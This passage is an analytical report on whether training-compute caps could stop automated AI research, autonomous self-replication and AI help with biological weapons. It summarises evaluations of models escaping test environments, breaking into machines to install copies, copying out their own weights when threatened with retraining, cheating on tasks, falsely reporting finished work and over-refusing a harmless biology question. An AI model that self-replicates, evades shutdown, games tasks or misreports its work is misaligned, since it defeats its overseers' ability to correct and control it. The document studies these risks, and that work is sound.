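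The authors think the engineers' answer is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But they also think the gain per point has been increasing, so an average over recent years may understate it. Two of them write in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Even if AI research accelerated, the results might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks where it can easily check whether an idea works, such as making code run faster. Some of these tasks leave little room for improvement. Code that already runs at half a chip's maximum speed, for example, can get at most twice as fast. AI could exhaust such improvements without learning to make conceptual breakthroughs or design weapons. This weakens the claim that automated research leads to every other dangerous capability,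 though an AI system looking for narrow gains might find methods that apply much more widely.

### How much of the research AI does now

Benchmarks show rapid progress on parts of AI research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results, given the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

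According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This figure measures the use of AI for coding, so it can rise steeply from a low start without the research getting much faster.

Measures closer to the speed of research show a smaller effect. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company's engineers estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that Claude writes a large majority of the code the company merges, but that it does not yet believe its research is moving twice as fast as it would without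 AI.

The gap exists partly because people still review the code. As Claude writes more of it, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts determine how long the whole takes. Automating review would remove this bottleneck, but it would also remove one of the main ways people supervise the research.

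OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Both the claim and the chart come from OpenAI itself, and heavy spending shows only that researchers find the agents worth using.

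Outside tests have given less impressive results. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts to have language models do research on their own. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models were weak both at picking good ideas, known as research taste, and at carrying them out. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that human review is not the only bottleneck.

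METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve on a highly optimised version, but they made only small contributions. METR estimated that a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour, though it calls this figure very uncertain.

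The agents found easy improvements early, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples. The contest is a single task, but it should suit AI well because an agent can test every idea by timing it. If agents run out of ideas even there, running more copies of them will not be enough to sustain the loop.

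These results describe the models available at the time, and capabilities are changing quickly. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A treaty that took several years to negotiate could easily arrive too late to prevent this.

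### Where the line would go

A treaty against automated AI research has to specify roughly where ordinary assistance ends. A model that can write and debug a bank's software can also do much of the engineering in an AI laboratory, so a ban on training models that can do this engineering would also cover ordinary commercial coding models. AI's share of the research also rises gradually, and people may keep nominal control throughout.

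The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which people still set the direction, but a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. A ban that covered only research done without human involvement would permit this scenario, even though AI would do nearly all the work and the research could move very fast.

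Clymer and colleagues offer two more precise thresholds. A company crosses the lower one when going without AI agents in its software research would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. At the higher one, AI agents could within about a year improve AI to a catastrophic level, such as being able to kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need little human help and less than 100 times the training compute of the current frontier. Clymer and colleagues are not sure that anyone will ever reach the higher threshold, and they intend both to aid discussion rather than trigger action.

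Because of its compute allowance, the higher threshold includes some systems that a cap could still stop. For example, AI agents that needed 50 times the frontier's training compute to reach catastrophic capabilities would meet the definition, but a cap at the frontier could still stop them. Only the included systems that a cap could not stop support the claim that this is the last chance for a cap to work.

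By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also had safety policies that covered AI improving AI. DeepMind warns that misuse of models that speed up AI progress could lead people to build or spread other powerful models unsafely. Forethought suggests that companies agree not to exceed a certain pace of software progress, perhaps five times the recent rate, without strong security, safeguards against misaligned AI and outside approval for major decisions. Such a rule targets acceleration directly, but outsiders could check compliance only if companies let them see their internal research.

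None of these thresholds corresponds to a fixed level of model capability, and there may be no such level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. The number depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research, how well improvements carry over to the next model, and how quickly further progress becomes harder. The same model might therefore set off an acceleration at one company but not at another.

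Supporters of a cap can reply that a treaty does not have to identify the exact amount of training compute that makes automated AI research possible, as long as it sets the cap safely below that amount. This reply is sound for anyone who accepts that a cap with a large safety margin would also forbid many models that are useful for ordinary programming and pose no danger by themselves. The cap would still fail if a model that could do the research already existed, because the company that had it could keep using it.

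### Limits on running models and on experiments

A training cap does not stop developers from using thousands of copies of an existing model for AI research, and it allows any number of experiments below the limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company could still run a thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each, which together would use a hundred times as much compute as the largest run allowed.

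A limit on each company's total experimental compute would therefore restrict the research more directly. Clymer and colleagues suggest compute limits on experiments inside companies as a way to detect and prevent misuse by AI agents. A treaty could apply the same idea to each company as a whole.

How much a limit on experiments would slow research depends on whether better thinking can replace them. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this from past data was inconclusive. Forethought lists several ways automated researchers might manage with less compute. They could catch design errors in advance, end unpromising runs early or work on methods such as prompting that need little compute. They could also learn from smaller models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But if these substitutes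 worked poorly, the limit could slow both human and automated researchers.

Limits on running models would be harder to design. The chips and models that could run a large AI workforce also serve ordinary customers, so a limit low enough to prevent such a workforce could also shut down popular services. Aguirre's proposed limit on running speed applies to each AI system separately, so thousands of copies could each stay far below it. Regulators would have to treat copies that work together as a single system, and developers would dispute which copies were working together.

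Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. That check alone cannot identify automated research, because a model doing AI research, such as reading papers and writing code, is an existing model being run. Their treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. These methods would become less effective as AI took over the work, because a largely automated laboratory would have few people who could be interviewed or report violations.

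The best reply in favour of a training cap is that ideas alone do not make a model more capable. A developer usually has to train a model to use them, and some ideas help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme hypothetical case in which algorithmic efficiency helps only up to the level of available compute. A developer with 10 units of compute could raise capability from 10 to 100 by raising efficiency from 1 to 10, but further efficiency gains would add nothing until it got more compute. If reality were like this, a cap would keep working after AI had taken over the research.

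Some evidence supports a weaker version of this. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that methods have improved faster for frontier-scale training than for small runs. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they cared about those runs. Under a lasting cap, they would have good reason to direct their research, and their AI researchers, towards small runs. They might also get more from existing models through prompting and short post-training, which would make large training runs less important.

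Whether a compute cap has to come before automated research depends on how much researchers can achieve with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both.

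## The case for stopping autonomous replication

People could lose the ability to switch off an AI system well before anyone builds a superintelligence or automates AI research. If a system can copy itself to new machines and obtain the computing power to run there, shutting down the original does not stop it. Supporters of a cap aimed at autonomous replication argue that this ability would make any other fault in the system permanent, so action is needed before training.

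### Why nobody could recall it

Companies usually run their most capable models in data centres they own or rent. If a model starts doing harm, the company can withdraw and retrain it, but it can't do this to copies on other people's machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says there would be "no single off switch" for such copies. Any copy that defenders missed could make more, so they would have to disable all of them, and some might be in countries whose governments were slow to help.

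METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such agents could be hard to find if they supported themselves legally. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, an online forum post, points out that they might earn money from freelance work or from selling software, which would attract less attention than crime.

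Tests come only after training, and this general problem is worse for autonomous replication. To find out whether a model can replicate, its developer has to run it and give it tools, which also gives it a first chance to escape. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during tests that should have contained them. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes one of these agents, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Developers evidently cannot rely on a test environment to contain a model whose abilities they are still measuring, although reaching an outside system is far short of replicating.

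Developers' own policies offer less protection than they once did. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally made autonomous replication a reason to require stronger safeguards. The company weakened that rule in 2024 and dropped replication from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer holds up releases. The companies may have decided that replication does little harm by itself, but a state would find it harder to abandon a treaty than a developer does to abandon a voluntary limit on its own.

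### Four parts of the ability

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four parts. AISI worked backwards from a successful replication to the skills it would require, then wrote 20 evaluations to measure them.

| Part | Example of a test | How models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computing power | Open an account with a simulated cloud provider | Well, except at identity checks |
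| Obtaining a copy of its own parameters | Move parameters off a protected server | Poorly against realistic defences |
| Installing the copy on new machines | Create copies across a network that can make copies in turn | Poorly |
| Persisting | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Poorly at lasting set-ups built from scratch |

AISI tested seven frontier models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so on a single task, a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would score about 50%. That may be a fair measure for opening an account, where a failure has little consequence, but it is a poor one for any step where a failed attempt would raise an alarm.

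No model passed the identity check, a simple version of the checks banks run on new customers. AISI thought that failing such checks would keep models out of the ordinary financial system unless people helped them, though it expected scores to rise as image generators improved.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still strongest at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

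The 60% figure covers separate, simplified tasks, whereas a real system would have to complete every part in sequence without anyone noticing. With an independent 60% chance at each of the four parts, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

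RepliBench provides better evidence that a model cannot replicate than that it can, since a model that fails at a necessary part probably can't do the whole. But a low score may understate what a model can do, because some models reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, and others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue.

### The Fudan claims

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI could replicate itself. The title of their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), refers to international statements that name self-replication as a line AI must not cross. They gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software to run commands on a computer and told each to replicate itself on that computer. In ten trials each, Meta's model produced a separate,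 working copy five times and Alibaba's nine times. OpenAI and Google had recently reported that more capable models could complete only a few of the necessary subtasks.

In a later, larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 of them replicated themselves at least once. The smallest had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as model size increased from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters.

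These experiments left out most of what makes replication hard. The systems had access to their own parameters and a machine they could use, and nobody was trying to stop them. They only had to install themselves by copying files, starting programs and fixing errors. In one 2024 scenario, a system copied itself to avoid being shut down, but only because the researchers had inserted code instructing it to do so when the shutdown signal arrived. The 2025 paper also reports more worrying cases, in which a system copied itself without explicit instructions.

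The samples are also small, and five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 24% and 76%. The experiments still establish that the models can sometimes copy themselves. If the red line is copying oneself on request to an available machine, open-weight models had crossed it by the end of 2024. The Fudan experiments did not test a stricter red line, which is spreading in a way that people cannot stop.

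### Replication that starts with a break-in

In 2026, Air and colleagues, who work with the security lab Palisade Research, came closer to testing the whole process. Their agents had to break into another machine on a test network and leave a working AI model running there. The table gives success rates with and without the attempts that a model refused.

| Model | Successes, excluding refusals | Success rate | Rate including refusals |
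|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models, made by Alibaba, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own parameters, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The highest number in the table is therefore not a rate of self-replication.

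In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single initial instruction. Such chains are not yet reliable. In separate tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time on the first machine, and its copies succeeded 9% of the time on the next and 6% on the one after that. The chance of three successes in a row, each at the first try, is therefore about one in a thousand, though it would be higher if copies could keep trying.

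The machines had planted weaknesses and no further defences, and the researchers told the agents which one to attack. An agent on the open internet would have to find a vulnerable machine with enough specialised chips to run it, which Air and colleagues think would probably be the main bottleneck. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Futurism, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said moving 100 gigabytes at every step would be very conspicuous on a company's network.

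Palisade also built a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the researchers assume an unlimited supply of targets and call the result an upper limit rather than a realistic forecast.

The need for large machines may not last. In October 2026, Anthropic said that small models might be months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). In its experiments, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the steps involved but struggled. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. Anthropic simplified these tests by removing some security steps, so they share the main weakness of Palisade's tests. Still,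 if the forecast is right, a replicating model could copy itself to far more machines.

### Whether a system would try

All of this evidence concerns models' ability to replicate. AISI has seen no model try to do so spontaneously, and Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. The known attempts mostly follow particular prompts or training. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own parameters in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

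A system could also copy itself because that is a sensible way to do its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must keep an AI service running as demand changes, and a newer version in which an automated process keeps shutting services down. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents under similar, realistic working pressures. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models in that study tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines. An engineer might make the same choice, so this is weak evidence of a drive to survive, but it suggests that an agent could begin copying itself without one.

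80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, on METR's early 2026 investigation of AI companies, explains that training rewards agents for appearing to solve a problem by any means they can find, and that agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks. An agent trained this way might take extra computing power just to finish its work.

A criminal group could also release a replicating agent on purpose, even if the agent had no motive of its own. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the hardware for the models they tested costs between $1 and $8 an hour. A cap would guard against this only if it kept the ability to replicate out of models that such groups could obtain.

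### Containing a weak replicator

People may be able to stop a system even if it can spread. Ordinary malware has copied itself between computers for decades, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the AI version less novel than it seems. But an AI agent has an advantage over a conventional computer worm, which depends on weaknesses its author chose. When defenders repair one weakness, the agent can look for another.

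The number of copies grows only if the average copy makes more than one other before defenders remove it. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to replicate, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If each attempt takes an hour, a copy that lasts 10 days can make 240 attempts, so the population grows if more than one in 240 succeeds. If defenders remove each copy after six hours, more than one in six has to succeed. This assumes that suitable targets never run out, and an agent that moves very large files should be easier to notice than most intruders. Faster detection could therefore contain a replicator that would otherwise spread, even without a limit on training.

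METR's findings also suggest that early replicators could be contained. METR studied whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary of the investigation, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the models could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down.

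Supporters of a cap can reply that even if rogue copies were contained, a few might survive for years and become more capable. Air and colleagues note that a capable system might switch to a different model, so an agent that still had some money and machines could install a better open-weight model whenever one came out. However, companies and governments would have the same new models and far more chips, and a rogue population large enough to compete with them would be much easier to find.

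The recall argument therefore shows that the harm might be permanent, but not that it would be large. AISI says it could range from a minor annoyance, like a particularly malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. The severity depends mostly on the replicator's other abilities. A permanent nuisance would hardly justify an international ban on training, but a replicator that was also good at breaking into well-defended systems might.

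### Protecting the parameters instead

Better security for model parameters looks like a much cheaper remedy than a compute cap. A model that cannot obtain its parameters cannot copy itself, and realistic defences against obtaining them were among the obstacles that stopped the models in RepliBench. The same defences keep out human thieves, and the developer can still train and sell the model.

Security does nothing about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In some of Palisade's tests, the agents fetched the Qwen parameters from a public website on their own initiative rather than copying them from the machine they were on. A state that relied on security would also have to stop developers from publishing any model able to replicate, and persuade other states to do the same. A closed model might still install an open one elsewhere, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the tests,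 though the weaker, open model would then be the one that spread.

Security also has to hold at every company for as long as the model exists, whereas a cap has to hold only while someone might train it. This advantage of a cap applies only to models above the limit. A treaty with a cap would still need security rules for any model below the limit that could replicate, and those rules would leave less for the cap to prevent.

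### Models that already exist

The strongest objection is that a cap may already be too late. Every model that copied itself in Palisade's tests is open-weight, so no treaty can withdraw it. A cap meant to prevent even this limited form of replication would have to forbid training models no stronger than ones anyone can already download.

Supporters can answer that these models succeed only against easy targets. In their view, a cap should prevent systems that could get past real defences, fund themselves and survive a determined effort to remove them. No published test has shown a model that can do all three. On this view, a cap would keep the ability to replicate at a level defenders can still handle.

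That answer depends on larger training runs being the main way to build better replicators. The Fudan results partly support this, since larger models from roughly the same period did better. But in Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B never completed a replication, while its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of parameters, succeeded in 13% of the attempts it did not refuse. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tune the software around the open-weight models, and they think either step could raise success rates. A cap on new training runs would still let people take both steps with models they already have.

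## The case for stopping help with biological and chemical weapons

Once a model's parameters are public, nobody can withdraw it, even if it cannot copy itself. People who want a cap to target weapons add that a disease can spread far from where someone releases it, so one success by a small group could kill millions of people. They therefore argue that nobody should train a model that could give such a group the help it lacks.

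Few people both want to carry out a biological or chemical attack and know how. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI could give malicious people of average talent the ability they lack, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram fighters who have already used several chatbots, partly to design explosives.

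Biosecurity specialists often cite Aum Shinrikyo as an example of a small group using an unconventional weapon. In 1995 the cult released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo commuter trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack also shows why chemical weapons fit the argument less well than biological ones. Nerve gas does not reproduce, so the number of deaths depends on how much the attackers can make and spread. The claim that one successful attack could kill millions concerns biological weapons, as does most of the evidence.

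### Novices, specialists and states

Novices lack knowledge and laboratory skill, so AI that helps them could let more people attempt an attack. A trained specialist already has the basics, but might use AI to work faster, outside their own field, or on something more dangerous. A state programme has specialists, laboratories and money, so it would gain mainly speed and new designs.

The levels in AI companies' safety policies roughly follow this division. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and its "Critical" level includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background. Its CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has in mind users with more resources and expert support. Neither company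 has a separate level for states.

Both companies already apply safeguards designed for the novice level. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, they and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models could help novices develop biological weapons, which is a weaker claim than that the models do help. Anthropic's determination on CB-2 is also close. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic then updated the threshold in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

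The best-documented suspicious cases involve specialists. The five that Anthropic reported in 2026 all involved working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. In one, a scientist used Claude for a grant application on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. The company banned the accounts but says it cannot assert that anyone intended harm, since the same research can lead to a vaccine. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* adds that Anthropic considered its 2025 models too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology but no longer thinks this of its newer models.

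### Tests that virologists find hard

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known measure of what models know about practical work with viruses. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built it from 322 questions about why an experiment has failed and how to fix it. In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is marked right only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed at most about one time in 15.

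Three dozen leading virologists, each answering part of the test, averaged 22%. The latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Even in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR's 2026 post on lessons from biology trials.

Open-weight models do almost as well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a newer version of the test. Experts scored 21.1%, the company's Beam model 52%, and the best model 56.4%. Reflection AI also used a SecureBio test about pathogens that specialists consider possible weapons. All 13 models scored above 48%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

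These results show that models have knowledge that used to be scarce. But the virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material and doesn't require test-takers to carry out experiments.

### The laboratory trial

Researchers at the nonprofit Active Site and their colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether this knowledge helps people in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

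For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type that laboratories use routinely and that is not known to cause disease. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. This difference could easily be chance.

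AI may still have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including 69% against 55% in growing cells, and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success slightly less likely or twice as likely, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely for those models and users.

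The trial is much less informative about the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. They calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

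The tasks together also fell short of making a weapon. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and did not have to combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would face more obstacles but fewer restrictions, since the participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home. The researchers also measured success only among people they had asked to try. If AI persuades more people that they could carry out an attack, the danger could rise even when each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

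### Why test scores and trial results diverge

The models in the trial belonged to the generation that had already beaten virologists on written questions, so some of their ability did not carry over to laboratory work. Part of it is lost in conversation, because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. On the virology test itself, novices using models scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score by themselves, though the comparison is rough because the models may not have been the same.

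Even so, AI can help novices a lot with tasks done entirely on a computer. In experiments by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, published in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. Participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. But this barrier is lower than biologists had assumed. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*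 (2026) that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection.

A third cause was bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and found that the models frequently gave wrong instructions. Models from 2026 advised more accurately. This matters for a cap because better models can correct bad advice, though not novices' clumsiness. The trial is therefore reassuring about mid-2025 models but much less so about their successors, and no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published.

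Planning exercises have given mixed results. An OpenAI study of 100 people found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a later study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon.

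Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI asked 20 people without scientific training to spend five hours planning how to reconstruct a past pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Seventeen scored zero, and the company concluded that neither model materially helps novices. But the study had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much the models helped. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined total. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, which is reasonable when comparing averages. But the argument for a cap is about outliers, since it needs only one person to succeed.

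### Models trained on biological data

The experts in a New York Times analysis, as summarised by enikos.gr, worry more about models that learn directly from DNA and other biological data than about chatbots, because these models can produce sequences that do not exist in nature. In the same analysis, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers chatbots' net effect on today's biological risk relatively limited.

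Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Designing a virus that harms people is a different and probably harder problem, but the work shows that models can now write a working viral genome.

Specialised models like these can be very small. Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA, each of which counts as a token. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be nearly eighty times that amount, and Aguirre's proposed cap is far too high to affect such models.

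President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with this by setting a separate trigger of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower figure makes sense because these models are trained on only one subject, while a chatbot is trained on many. The trigger was still too high to cover Evo 1. The largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, used about 2.2 × 10^24 operations and would have exceeded the trigger more than twentyfold.

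A treaty could copy this arrangement, but officials would then have to decide which models belong under the lower of two caps. A developer could avoid the lower cap by adding enough ordinary text that biological data no longer made up most of the training data. Applying the 10^23 FLOP cap to every model would close this loophole but forbid nearly all the language models people now use. A separate cap on biological models would also restrict the research that produces vaccines and treatments more than any other cap in this debate.

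The two kinds of model can also be used together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that general-purpose agents can now operate specialised biological tools for people who could not use them alone. A pair of models may therefore be dangerous even when each is below its own limit.

### A cap below models already in use

Beam shows how low a cap on general models might have to be. It uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, and Reflection AI pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips for four weeks may have added as much again. Pretraining a model that scored well above the experts on virology questions therefore took only a third of the compute at which the EU's systemic-risk duties begin. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden Beam, while Aguirre's would have allowed a model with three hundred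 times as much pretraining.

A training-compute cap comes too late to keep out models that answer virology questions better than virologists, because people can already download several. Such a cap would also forbid a great deal of ordinary AI on the basis of a written test. A cap could instead aim to keep out models that demonstrably help novices in a laboratory, but nobody knows where to set it, because no published trial has found a model that clearly helps them. Proof might arrive only after such a model has been published.

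A supporter of the cap can accept all this and still want it set near the present level. Existing models seem to have been of limited use to novices so far, but the next ones might help them more by making fewer mistakes in their advice. In that case, a cap would be worth having even though it would not withdraw any existing model. Whether it would be the best way to prevent an attack depends on the alternatives.

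### Safeguards, filtered data and DNA screening

An attacker needs more than advice. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a long process that includes obtaining materials, producing and testing an agent, and releasing it, with obstacles at every stage. RAND's researchers propose four layers of defence: limits on dangerous information, controls on materials, early detection of misuse, and a fast response that can identify the attacker. Of these, a training cap would strengthen only the limits on dangerous information.

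Companies already block dangerous requests to their closed models and vet people who want advanced access. These safeguards can fail without anyone outside noticing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Safeguards also hinder legitimate research. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a biologist describes how Claude Opus 5.5 refused a harmless question about preparing clinical samples that four open-weight models answered. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85% to reduce such false alarms. A cap would also hinder legitimate research, but a company can correct an overcautious filter in a week.

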